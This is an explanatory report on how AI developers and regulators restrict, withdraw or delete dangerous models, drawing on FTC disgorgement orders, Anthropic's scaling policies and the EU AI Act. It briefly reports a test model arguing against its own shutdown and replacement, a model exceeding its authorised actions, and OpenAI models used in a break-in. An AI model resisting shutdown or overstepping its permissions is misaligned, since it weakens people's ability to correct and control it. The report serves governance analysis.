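Access restrictions hindered Hugging Face's staff when they wanted AI help to investigate the break-in, because the filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, regards the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. Such a programme is most useful if organisations join before they are attacked, or if the developer can admit new members within hours.

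GLM 5.2's developer had published the weights, so the investigators could run the model on their own terms, and an attacker could have done the same. Once the weights are public, account checks and suspensions no longer work, and anyone who runs the model can leave out a classifier that the developer published with it. Usage rules remain in the licence, but the developer can rarely enforce them against people whose activity it cannot see. Before publishing the weights, the developer can still stage the release by offering the model through its own service and monitoring how people use it.

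If other developers publish equally capable models, a developer that keeps its own weights private only delays access to a hazardous capability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon have hacking abilities comparable to those of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The delay is probably most useful in cybersecurity, where defenders with early access can find and fix faults before attackers have the same tools. It is likely to be less useful in biology, because vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen take much longer to prepare than a software update.

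## What does deleting a model's weights achieve?

Even the strictest limits on access leave a company with a dangerous model that someone could steal or a later manager could switch back on. Deleting every copy of the weights the company holds ends both risks, but it does nothing about copies that other people already have. Outsiders can hardly check that the company has deleted every copy, and a company that keeps its data and code can train a similar model again.

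Most practical experience with deleting models comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator that has made several companies destroy models because it objected to how they had collected or used people's data. None of its four main orders concerned a hazardous capability.

### What deletion prevents

A company has to protect a model's weights for as long as it keeps them. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Encryption and offline storage can lower the annual chance, but only deletion reduces it to zero from then on.

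Deletion also protects against later changes in who controls the weights. A company may promise never to run a model again, but new managers can break the promise, a government can demand the weights, and a buyer can acquire them if the company goes bankrupt.

Deleting a model's weights does not remove published or stolen copies. After a theft, deletion might do harm, because the company would lose the model it needs to work out what the thief can do and how to defend against it.

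### Finding every copy

A company usually has more than one file to delete. Training software saves checkpoints so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. There may also be automatic backups, compressed versions for cheaper hardware, and copies with cloud providers or business partners. The most dangerous copies may be the ones that a red team has trained to stop refusing. These are easy to overlook because researchers may have made them for a single experiment.

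Fine-tuned descendants need to be deleted too because they keep most of the original's knowledge. Distilled models are harder to judge. A student model trained on its teacher's answers about dangerous biology may have acquired the capability, while one trained on answers about tax law probably has not. Lee and colleagues used distillation to keep unwanted capabilities out of the student model. It would make sense, then, to test distilled models and delete only the dangerous ones. However, the company can't delete a model that a rival has secretly distilled from its own.

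The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the photo-storage company Everalbum is broader, covering any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with its app users' biometric data. That suits a penalty for misusing data, because it stops the company from benefiting even indirectly. A similar rule for hazardous models would also cover models derived from them that had learned nothing dangerous.

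The most detailed procedure for dealing with copies held by others is in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had 60 days to identify everyone, apart from government bodies, who had received its facial-recognition photos or anything derived from them. It had to send each recipient the complaint and the order, instruct them to delete the material and demand written confirmation. An instruction is weaker than deletion because a recipient may ignore it or may already have passed the material on.

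### Why outsiders can hardly verify it

Someone who doubts that unlearning worked can attack the model to see whether the knowledge comes back. Deletion can't be checked this way, because it should leave no model to test. An inspector can watch a company wipe a disk, but there may be a copy on another disk, and copying a file need not leave any mark on the original.

Encryption would make deletion easier. A company that has only ever stored the weights encrypted can make every copy useless at once by destroying the key. An outsider would still have to trust that nobody had kept the key or a decrypted copy.

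The FTC relies mainly on sworn statements. Everalbum had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed its models, and the FTC could inspect its records, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers. Everalbum also had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC said it would publish the report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. These measures give people a reason to tell the truth and may turn up a witness or an incriminating email, but they don't let investigators detect a hidden copy directly.

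The public may learn little about a deleted model. The AI company Clarifai received photos of users of the dating site OkCupid in 2014 and trained facial-recognition models on them. In April 2026 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the 3 million photos, and it told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models too. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

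### Training the model again

Deleting every copy of a model's weights still leaves the people who made the model, and usually the training data and code. Those people know that their method works, so a second attempt should involve fewer failed experiments than the first. For a leading model, the cost of computing alone would still be a large obstacle, but that cost falls as chips and training methods improve.

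Having to retrain may be no obstacle for smaller models. After the Everalbum settlement, LexBlog pointed out that a large company could absorb the loss of a model or two, collect new data and rebuild within days or weeks. The FTC makes companies destroy the data along with the models, but a developer that deletes a hazardous model voluntarily has no such obligation and may want to keep the data because most of it is harmless. Unless the developer filters the data or otherwise changes the training, the next model will probably have the same capability.

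### The FTC's four main cases

Before these cases, the FTC had let companies keep what they built with improperly obtained data. Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over misleading privacy controls, but neither had to give up its algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, contrasted those settlements with Everalbum's and called the new requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

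| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceiving Facebook users to harvest their data | The data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it | 10 days |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users about face recognition and about keeping their photos | Photos from deactivated accounts; face data used without consent; models built with users' face data | 30 days for photos, 90 for the rest |
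| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collecting children's data without parental consent | The data and any models built with it | 90 days for models |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Unfair use of facial recognition in shops | Photos, videos and any models derived from them | 45 days |

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had an app that collected data from at least 250,000 people who used it and from tens of millions of other Facebook users, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). The FTC's *Final Order* gave the firm ten days to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

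Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they opted in, as EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021) explains. The settlement included no fine, so losing the technology was the main punishment.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and the companies paid a $1.5 million penalty. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the deletion clause, which is worded almost the same as Everalbum's.

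Rite Aid's case comes closest to a dispute about a dangerous model, because the harm came from what the system did. From 2012 to 2020 the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, without first testing the system's accuracy. The FTC counted thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow customers, search them or accuse them in front of their families. Besides the deletion, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition in its shops. But the FTC objected to careless use of a system that worked badly, whereas a hazardous capability is dangerous because the model does the task well.

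The four cases are also weak legal precedents for destroying a model against its owner's will. Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the FTC's request for a decision, and the other companies settled, so no court had to rule on whether the FTC could force a company to destroy a model. European data-protection authorities have also considered erasing whole models, but again because of unlawful data.

### A retreat in 2025 and 2026

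IAPP's *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy* reports that an FTC official once described the destruction of algorithms as a "significant part" of the agency's approach to AI. The agency has since become much more reluctant to use this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March 2026 that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open.

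On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, over the photos that went to Clarifai. The settlement required no payment or deletion. According to The New Republic's *Trump's FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case*, a former FTC official complained that it would leave the models trained on the photos in place. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, reported its deletions a few weeks later. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data also required no deletion.

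The FTC's reversal in the case of Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, may matter more for hazardous capabilities. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr from offering a service that could help people write false reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the FTC no longer thought the alleged facts broke the law and considered the order a burden on innovation. It was acting on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which required it to review all its final orders.

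The Rytr order restricted a service rather than destroying a model, and its reversal leaves the four deletion orders in place. But Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC objected in principle to condemning a technology because people might misuse it. Concerns about hazardous capabilities are usually about possible misuse. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will demand evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a practice unfair. On that approach, the FTC would be unlikely to order a company to destroy a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

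### Removing part of a model instead

Lawyers call the remedy in these cases model disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits. It doesn't always require destroying the whole model. In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) describe several ways to remove the effects of particular data from a model. They worked at Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in alternatives to losing a whole model, but they openly discuss the drawbacks.

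Retraining from scratch on the remaining data guarantees that the removed data no longer influences the model. But retraining is expensive, and the new model will behave somewhat differently even on unrelated tasks, which can disrupt other software that depends on it. Unlearning avoids retraining from scratch but offers only a probabilistic guarantee. Achille and colleagues warn that common ways of estimating what each example contributed fail in large networks.

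In compartmentalised training, the developer prepares for deletion by splitting the data into parts called shards, training a smaller model on each and combining the models' outputs. To remove a document, the developer discards or retrains only the model trained on it. In image recognition tests, removing an example took as little as 0.3 per cent of the computation needed for full retraining, but the combined models made more errors. Smaller shards reduce the computation needed for removal but leave each model with less training data.

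Sharding works much better for removing one person's photos than for removing a dangerous subject. Suppose a developer has spread its documents at random over 100 shards and later finds 1,000 on the subject. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain the model for every shard. It could instead put the whole subject in one shard and drop that shard with almost no computation, but it would then have to identify the dangerous documents before training, as with filtering. Achille and colleagues also note that models trained on such uniform material tend to be biased and hard to combine with others.

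They also describe a method that limits the effect of each example from the start. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that nobody can reliably tell whether the developer used a particular example. If an observer who tries to tell has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of correctly detecting the example is at most

e^ε · α + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance is at most about 5.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing. For a group of examples, ε grows in proportion to the group's size. With 50 examples it is 5, and the formula gives a limit of more than 700 per cent, which is no limit at all. A dangerous subject may fill thousands of documents, so this guarantee would not keep a model from learning it.

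Achille and colleagues designed these methods for defective or improperly used data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) similarly presents disgorgement and unlearning as possible remedies for problematic data that was not dealt with before training. As with filtering and unlearning, a capability may remain after the documents are removed. Deleting the whole model avoids that uncertainty, at least for the copies the company controls.

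### Why a company might keep the weights

Investigators may need to run a model again to find out why it did something harmful, because they can't tell from logs of its past behaviour how it would have responded to a slightly different situation. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which meant it could still be run again.

Even the FTC's deletion orders allow companies to keep evidence. Everalbum could keep material that a government agency asked for or that pending litigation required, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and confirm its destruction within 30 days of the obligation ending. A developer could likewise keep a hazardous model encrypted and offline until an investigation ends, though the model could be stolen in the meantime.

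Scientists can also compare old models with newer ones to see when a dangerous ability appeared, or use them to test whether a new unlearning method works. And if a deleted model turns out not to have been dangerous, the company must pay for another full training run to replace it.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has released and, from then on, of every model in significant internal use. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

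Anthropic still retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It considers the weights cheap to store and wants to be able to bring a model back, partly because some users value particular models and researchers can still learn from old ones.

Safety is another reason to keep a model's weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to behave this way if their weights are kept after retirement. This is a modest argument against routine deletion, because the tests concerned replacement and do not show that promising to keep the weights changes how a model behaves.

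Anthropic's remaining reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and retirement might affect them. The company therefore interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. If models have morally relevant interests, deletion would have a moral downside that the FTC never had to consider in its cases. Nobody knows whether they do, and a serious risk to human lives could outweigh that downside even if they do.

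### Could Anthropic still delete a dangerous model?

Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights has no exception for safety. It only requires Anthropic to keep the weights, so Anthropic can still withdraw a dangerous model, encrypt its weights and move them offline. Deleting a released model because of a hazardous capability would break the commitment as written. Anthropic's scaling policy has had a deletion clause, and Anthropic does not explain in the commitment how the two fit together.

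The promise does not, however, cover a model that Anthropic has neither released nor used much internally. It also guarantees preservation only for the company's lifetime and leaves open what would happen to the weights if the company failed. They might then pass to an owner with weaker security.

If Alder's developer had made the same promise, it could still delete Alder today, because it has only trained and tested the model. Once it released Alder, it would have to choose between breaking the promise and guarding the weights indefinitely.

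## In what order do developers apply these measures?

Anthropic published the clearest written order in May 2025. It would start with temporary safeguards, withdraw the model from service if those were not enough, and delete the weights if it could not protect them from theft. In February 2026 it dropped this order. Its policy now relies on arguments that the risk is acceptable and leaves the choice of measure open. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their most dangerous models and kept the weights.

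### The ladder of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a set of voluntary if-then promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic would apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. ASL-3 had a deployment standard, meant to stop users from getting dangerous help through the service, and a security standard, meant to stop thieves from taking the weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

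The policy also covered the awkward case in which a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready.

| Situation | Danger from users | Danger from theft |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary measures can give equal protection | Block some answers, pass dangerous subjects to a weaker model, or make monitoring more sensitive | Move the weights to an isolated network built only for them |
| Temporary measures are not enough | Withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold instead | Delete the weights |
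| A new model in training is as capable or more so | Training may continue | Pause training until the security standard is met |

Withdrawal and deletion deal with different dangers, so deletion is not simply the next step after withdrawal. If Alder's developer followed this policy and could guard the weights but had filters that did not work, it would take Alder out of service, keep the weights, and bring the model back once the filters were ready. It would have to delete Alder if ordinary criminals could break into the network that held the weights and it had no safer place for them, even if the filters worked perfectly.

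Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw or delete a model, because temporary measures would usually be available. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve these temporary measures and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

According to a footnote in the policy, if several temporary measures were all safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least. For example, if closer monitoring and a block on all biology questions both met the standard, it would choose the monitoring, which most customers would never notice. So the policy set a minimum level of safety and ranked the measures that met it by convenience, not by how much risk they removed. This is reasonable if the company can measure safety well. Otherwise, the rule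 favours the mildest measure that somebody is willing to call adequate, and the people making that judgement are also responsible for the company's revenue.

The security standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not staff with access to the systems that handle the weights, or state programmes that singled out Anthropic. Anthropic would therefore not have had to delete a model merely because a determined government could steal it. It reasoned that help with weapons at this level was dangerous mainly if many people got hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than a theft. For states, it relied on further testing to confirm that the model would add little to what they could already do.

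### Where the other measures fit

Anthropic applied refusal training before any of these steps, as part of ASL-2, the baseline for all its models at the time. But it did not count refusals when judging how dangerous a model was, so a model that knew how to make a weapon but refused to explain would still have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's testers had to assume that attackers might trick the model or steal it, so they tested versions without the refusals, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

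For models above the threshold, Anthropic planned several layers of access restriction. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a description from October 2024 of the four it had in mind:

- controls that fit the safeguards to the customer, with looser settings for partners it had vetted
- classifiers that check requests and answers as they pass
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a small model might scan the traffic and call in a larger one when something looks suspicious
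- a procedure for finding and repairing new jailbreaks

This order is chronological and does not rank the measures by merit. Each layer is supposed to catch what the previous one missed, and the later layers can use more computation because no customer is waiting for them.

The ladder includes neither data filtering nor unlearning. Filtering could not have helped because the ladder applied to models that already existed. Unlearning could in principle have been a temporary measure, but it would have had to give the same assurance as the full standard, and in most published tests a little fine-tuning restored the knowledge.

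This policy made it nearly impossible to publish a model's weights once the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic noted that fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards, so a model with public weights might never pass the test attacks that the deployment standard required. The same problem applied to a fine-tuning service that untrusted customers could use unmonitored.

This gives an order for three of the five measures, though Anthropic never wrote it out as one list. Anthropic gives every model refusal training. If a model may be dangerous, it also restricts access, and withdraws the model completely if milder limits fall short. It deletes weights only when it can't guard them.

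Developers may never have faced a situation that required the last steps, withdrawing a model and deleting its weights. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and says it did so alone and at a reasonable cost. Because the safeguards were ready in time, it had no need for either step.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), whose contents list has no counterpart to the old section on restricting deployment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also dropped a promise it had made since 2023 to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not in place.

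Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. One is that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish there are stronger models. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had the same problem with a threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

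Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act together. But governments had come to put competitiveness first, and a company unsure whether a model had crossed one could make only a weak case to them.

The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation. RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it decided against making the higher levels easy to meet because that would have undermined the point of the policy.

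All three rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. This is a serious argument against promising to stop training, but a weaker one against the other measures. A company that withdraws one model and offers a weaker one loses money but can continue its research, and deleting a model that criminals could easily steal protects people whatever competitors do.

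The other reasons don't explain very well why Anthropic dropped the ladder, either. They concern levels above ASL-3, for which Anthropic had never decided on safeguards. But it had written the ladder for ASL-3, which it reports was feasible. It could have kept the ladder for the threats it understood and promised less about the others.

The rewrite did remove a contradiction. In November 2025 Anthropic had promised to preserve the weights of every model it released, but for nearly four months afterward its policy still required it to delete weights it could not protect.

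### Arguments instead of a sequence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". The company prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and which attackers the argument has to cover. It revised the policy again in April, May and July, changing the thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the same approach to controls.

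| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What a dangerous capability calls for | Set deployment and security standards | A strong argument that the risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| What happens if safeguards fall short | Temporary measures, then withdrawal or deletion | No set sequence |
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | When a model in training needs security that is not ready | In two situations that depend on its competitors |
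| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; also the board and the Trust, if the case rests largely on what rivals are doing |

Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers and exemptions for trusted users, against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It plans to extend those protections to more subjects to cover new weapons of this kind. It recommends that all developers make it unlikely that even a well-funded team could reliably get past the safeguards or misuse stolen weights, but says it can't promise to meet all such recommendations on its own.

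Access restriction is therefore still the measure used for a model that could help with weapons. Version 3.4 no longer specifies what comes next if the restrictions fail, and it does not mention deletion, unlearning or filtering dangerous subjects from training data.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, which it calls "highly capable". Skill at biology alone does not qualify a model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. If a competitor adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic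 promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay. Since version 3.1, it has also said that it may pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

In place of the ladder, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards on Anthropic's models and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic believes the industry's overall risk is high, but defends going ahead partly because other developers are creating the same risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs.

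The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. It rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from certain kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic makes separate arguments for threats it could reverse and threats it could not, and lists ways it might be wrong, for instance because a model recognises that it is being tested.

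An argument of this kind can take account of a new attack or safeguard more easily than a list written years earlier. It is harder, though, to hold a company to such an argument. An outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had withdrawn a model, but whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic admits that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to judge the arguments of all the leading developers. Its own policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

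### A threshold met in November 2026

The new policy had its first big test on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the statement to investors was about where the research is heading, not about a single model.

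Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI development, and required at least security against theft by states. Version 3.4 recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly that strength. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research at this stage, keep complete records of its AI development for AI systems to search for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically, and develop better attacks on its own safeguards.

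Anthropic must also delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor at this level has its risks under control. Either kind of evidence would be hard to get, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. If Anthropic meets the threshold but has neither, it must explain itself but may continue.

One of Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic is that its new policy abandons the promise to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its very strict biology filters and the delay of Claude Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left the company no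 choice. Calvin is right about the text of the policy, and Amodei's examples show that a company may restrict a model without having promised to. But users and regulators can't count on restraint that depends on who is in charge. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required)" to hold it back.

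### What the companies have done with dangerous models

The Mythos case also shows that a developer's conduct can follow its policy only loosely. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders because of its hacking abilities. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which had just taken effect, set no separate threshold for hacking, and neither does version 3.4. In 2025, Anthropic had only listed hacking as a capability to watch and noted that it might consider tiered access or a phased release. One of its most prominent restrictions was therefore an ad hoc decision, although it took the form that the note had suggested.

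Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies have since added similar classifiers against biological weapons. In 2026, OpenAI largely followed Anthropic's old sequence of measures. It released GPT-6 Astra with the most dangerous functions limited to a small group, and it locked away the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in instead of deleting it.

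OpenAI treated a later model similarly. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

Keeping the model makes sense if the fault lies in its behaviour rather than its knowledge, because more fine-tuning might correct the behaviour and OpenAI would not have to pay for another pretraining run. However, OpenAI must still guard the weights, and it will also decide when the model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's former sequence of measures would probably have led to the same outcome, provided that the weights were secure. Anthropic would have kept the model out of service until the safeguards were ready, without deleting it.

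## In what order can regulators require these measures?

Neither European nor American law sets a fixed order. The EU's AI Act lists measures from mild to severe and lets the European Commission choose any that are necessary and appropriate. In June 2026 the US government went almost straight to a severe measure. It barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which led Anthropic to shut both models down for everyone for over two weeks. These EU and US powers mainly concern access. European privacy regulators have the clearest power to have a model erased, but it depends on unlawful use of personal data, not on what the model can do.

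### Article 93 of the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The most advanced are classed as having systemic risk, and their providers must deal with dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

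The European Commission's *Article 93*, an online text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists what the Commission may request from a provider:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
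- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

The text does not oblige the Commission to try the listed measures in order, although they appear to escalate. It requires an evaluation only for the second item. Read literally, the text requires an evaluation before the Commission requests a better filter, but not before it requests a recall.

The article's opening words, "where necessary and appropriate", and the general EU principle of proportionality limit the Commission's choice. Under that principle, an authority choosing among several suitable measures must take the least burdensome one. If the Commission recalled a model when a new filter would have solved the problem, the provider would have a good case in court. If no filter could work, the Commission could go directly to a recall. The order therefore depends on the facts of each case, and the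 Commission has to justify it.

Under Article 101 of the Act, regulators can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it does not carry out a requested measure.

The AI Office may, but does not have to, open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. That gives the provider a reason to propose a milder measure, such as a programme for vetted users, before the Commission asks for a harsher one, so mild measures will probably come first more often than the text requires.

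The Commission's AI Office began by sending formal requests for information in late August 2026, some of them about safety, security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* treats the requests as the end of a grace period for providers.

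On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. Article 93 does not contain the phrase "in extreme cases", so Regnier's wording indicates that the Commission itself regards recall as a late step.

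### Withdrawing and recalling a model

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled after deployers (the organisations that use it) have received it.

Both definitions refer to AI systems, but Article 93 applies them to models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Nobody has yet had to decide how the definitions apply to models.

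The gap hardly matters for a closed model. Customers have no copy, so the provider can withdraw and recall the model at once by switching off its service. This de-deployment leaves the weights on the provider's computers. A measure limited to the EU market would not require the provider to switch the model off elsewhere.

Downloaded weights are much harder to fit into the definition, because a person who "returns" a file normally still has it. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its download page, ask hosting sites to remove the weights and tell known customers to stop using the model, but it could not reach every copy.

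A recall of this kind might still satisfy the law, because the definition covers measures "aiming" at return or disablement, whether or not they succeed. The provider could then comply fully while most copies remained in use. The recall would reach large European companies, which have reason to obey, but would do little about the people most likely to misuse the model. The Commission therefore has the most control over an open-weight model before publication, when it could still restrict the release.

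### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, for models with systemic risk, lists examples of mitigations:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering requests and answers
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse some requests
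- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users or by not publishing the weights at first

The list also includes newer techniques, such as tools for identifying AI agents. It roughly follows the order in which a developer builds and releases a model, but the Code gives the earlier items no priority. Signatories must choose mitigations that are appropriate and withstand attack, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model.

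That condition can change how the measures rank, even though it contains no ranking. For example, refusal training may be adequate as one of several safeguards for a closed model, but it would be hard to justify for an open-weight model. The open-weight provider would have to rely more on data filtering or show that the model is safe without refusals.

The Code is stricter when a risk is unacceptable. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them. As necessary, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safety or security measures, and then reassess the risks. The signatory may combine these steps as the case requires. They do not include deleting the weights.

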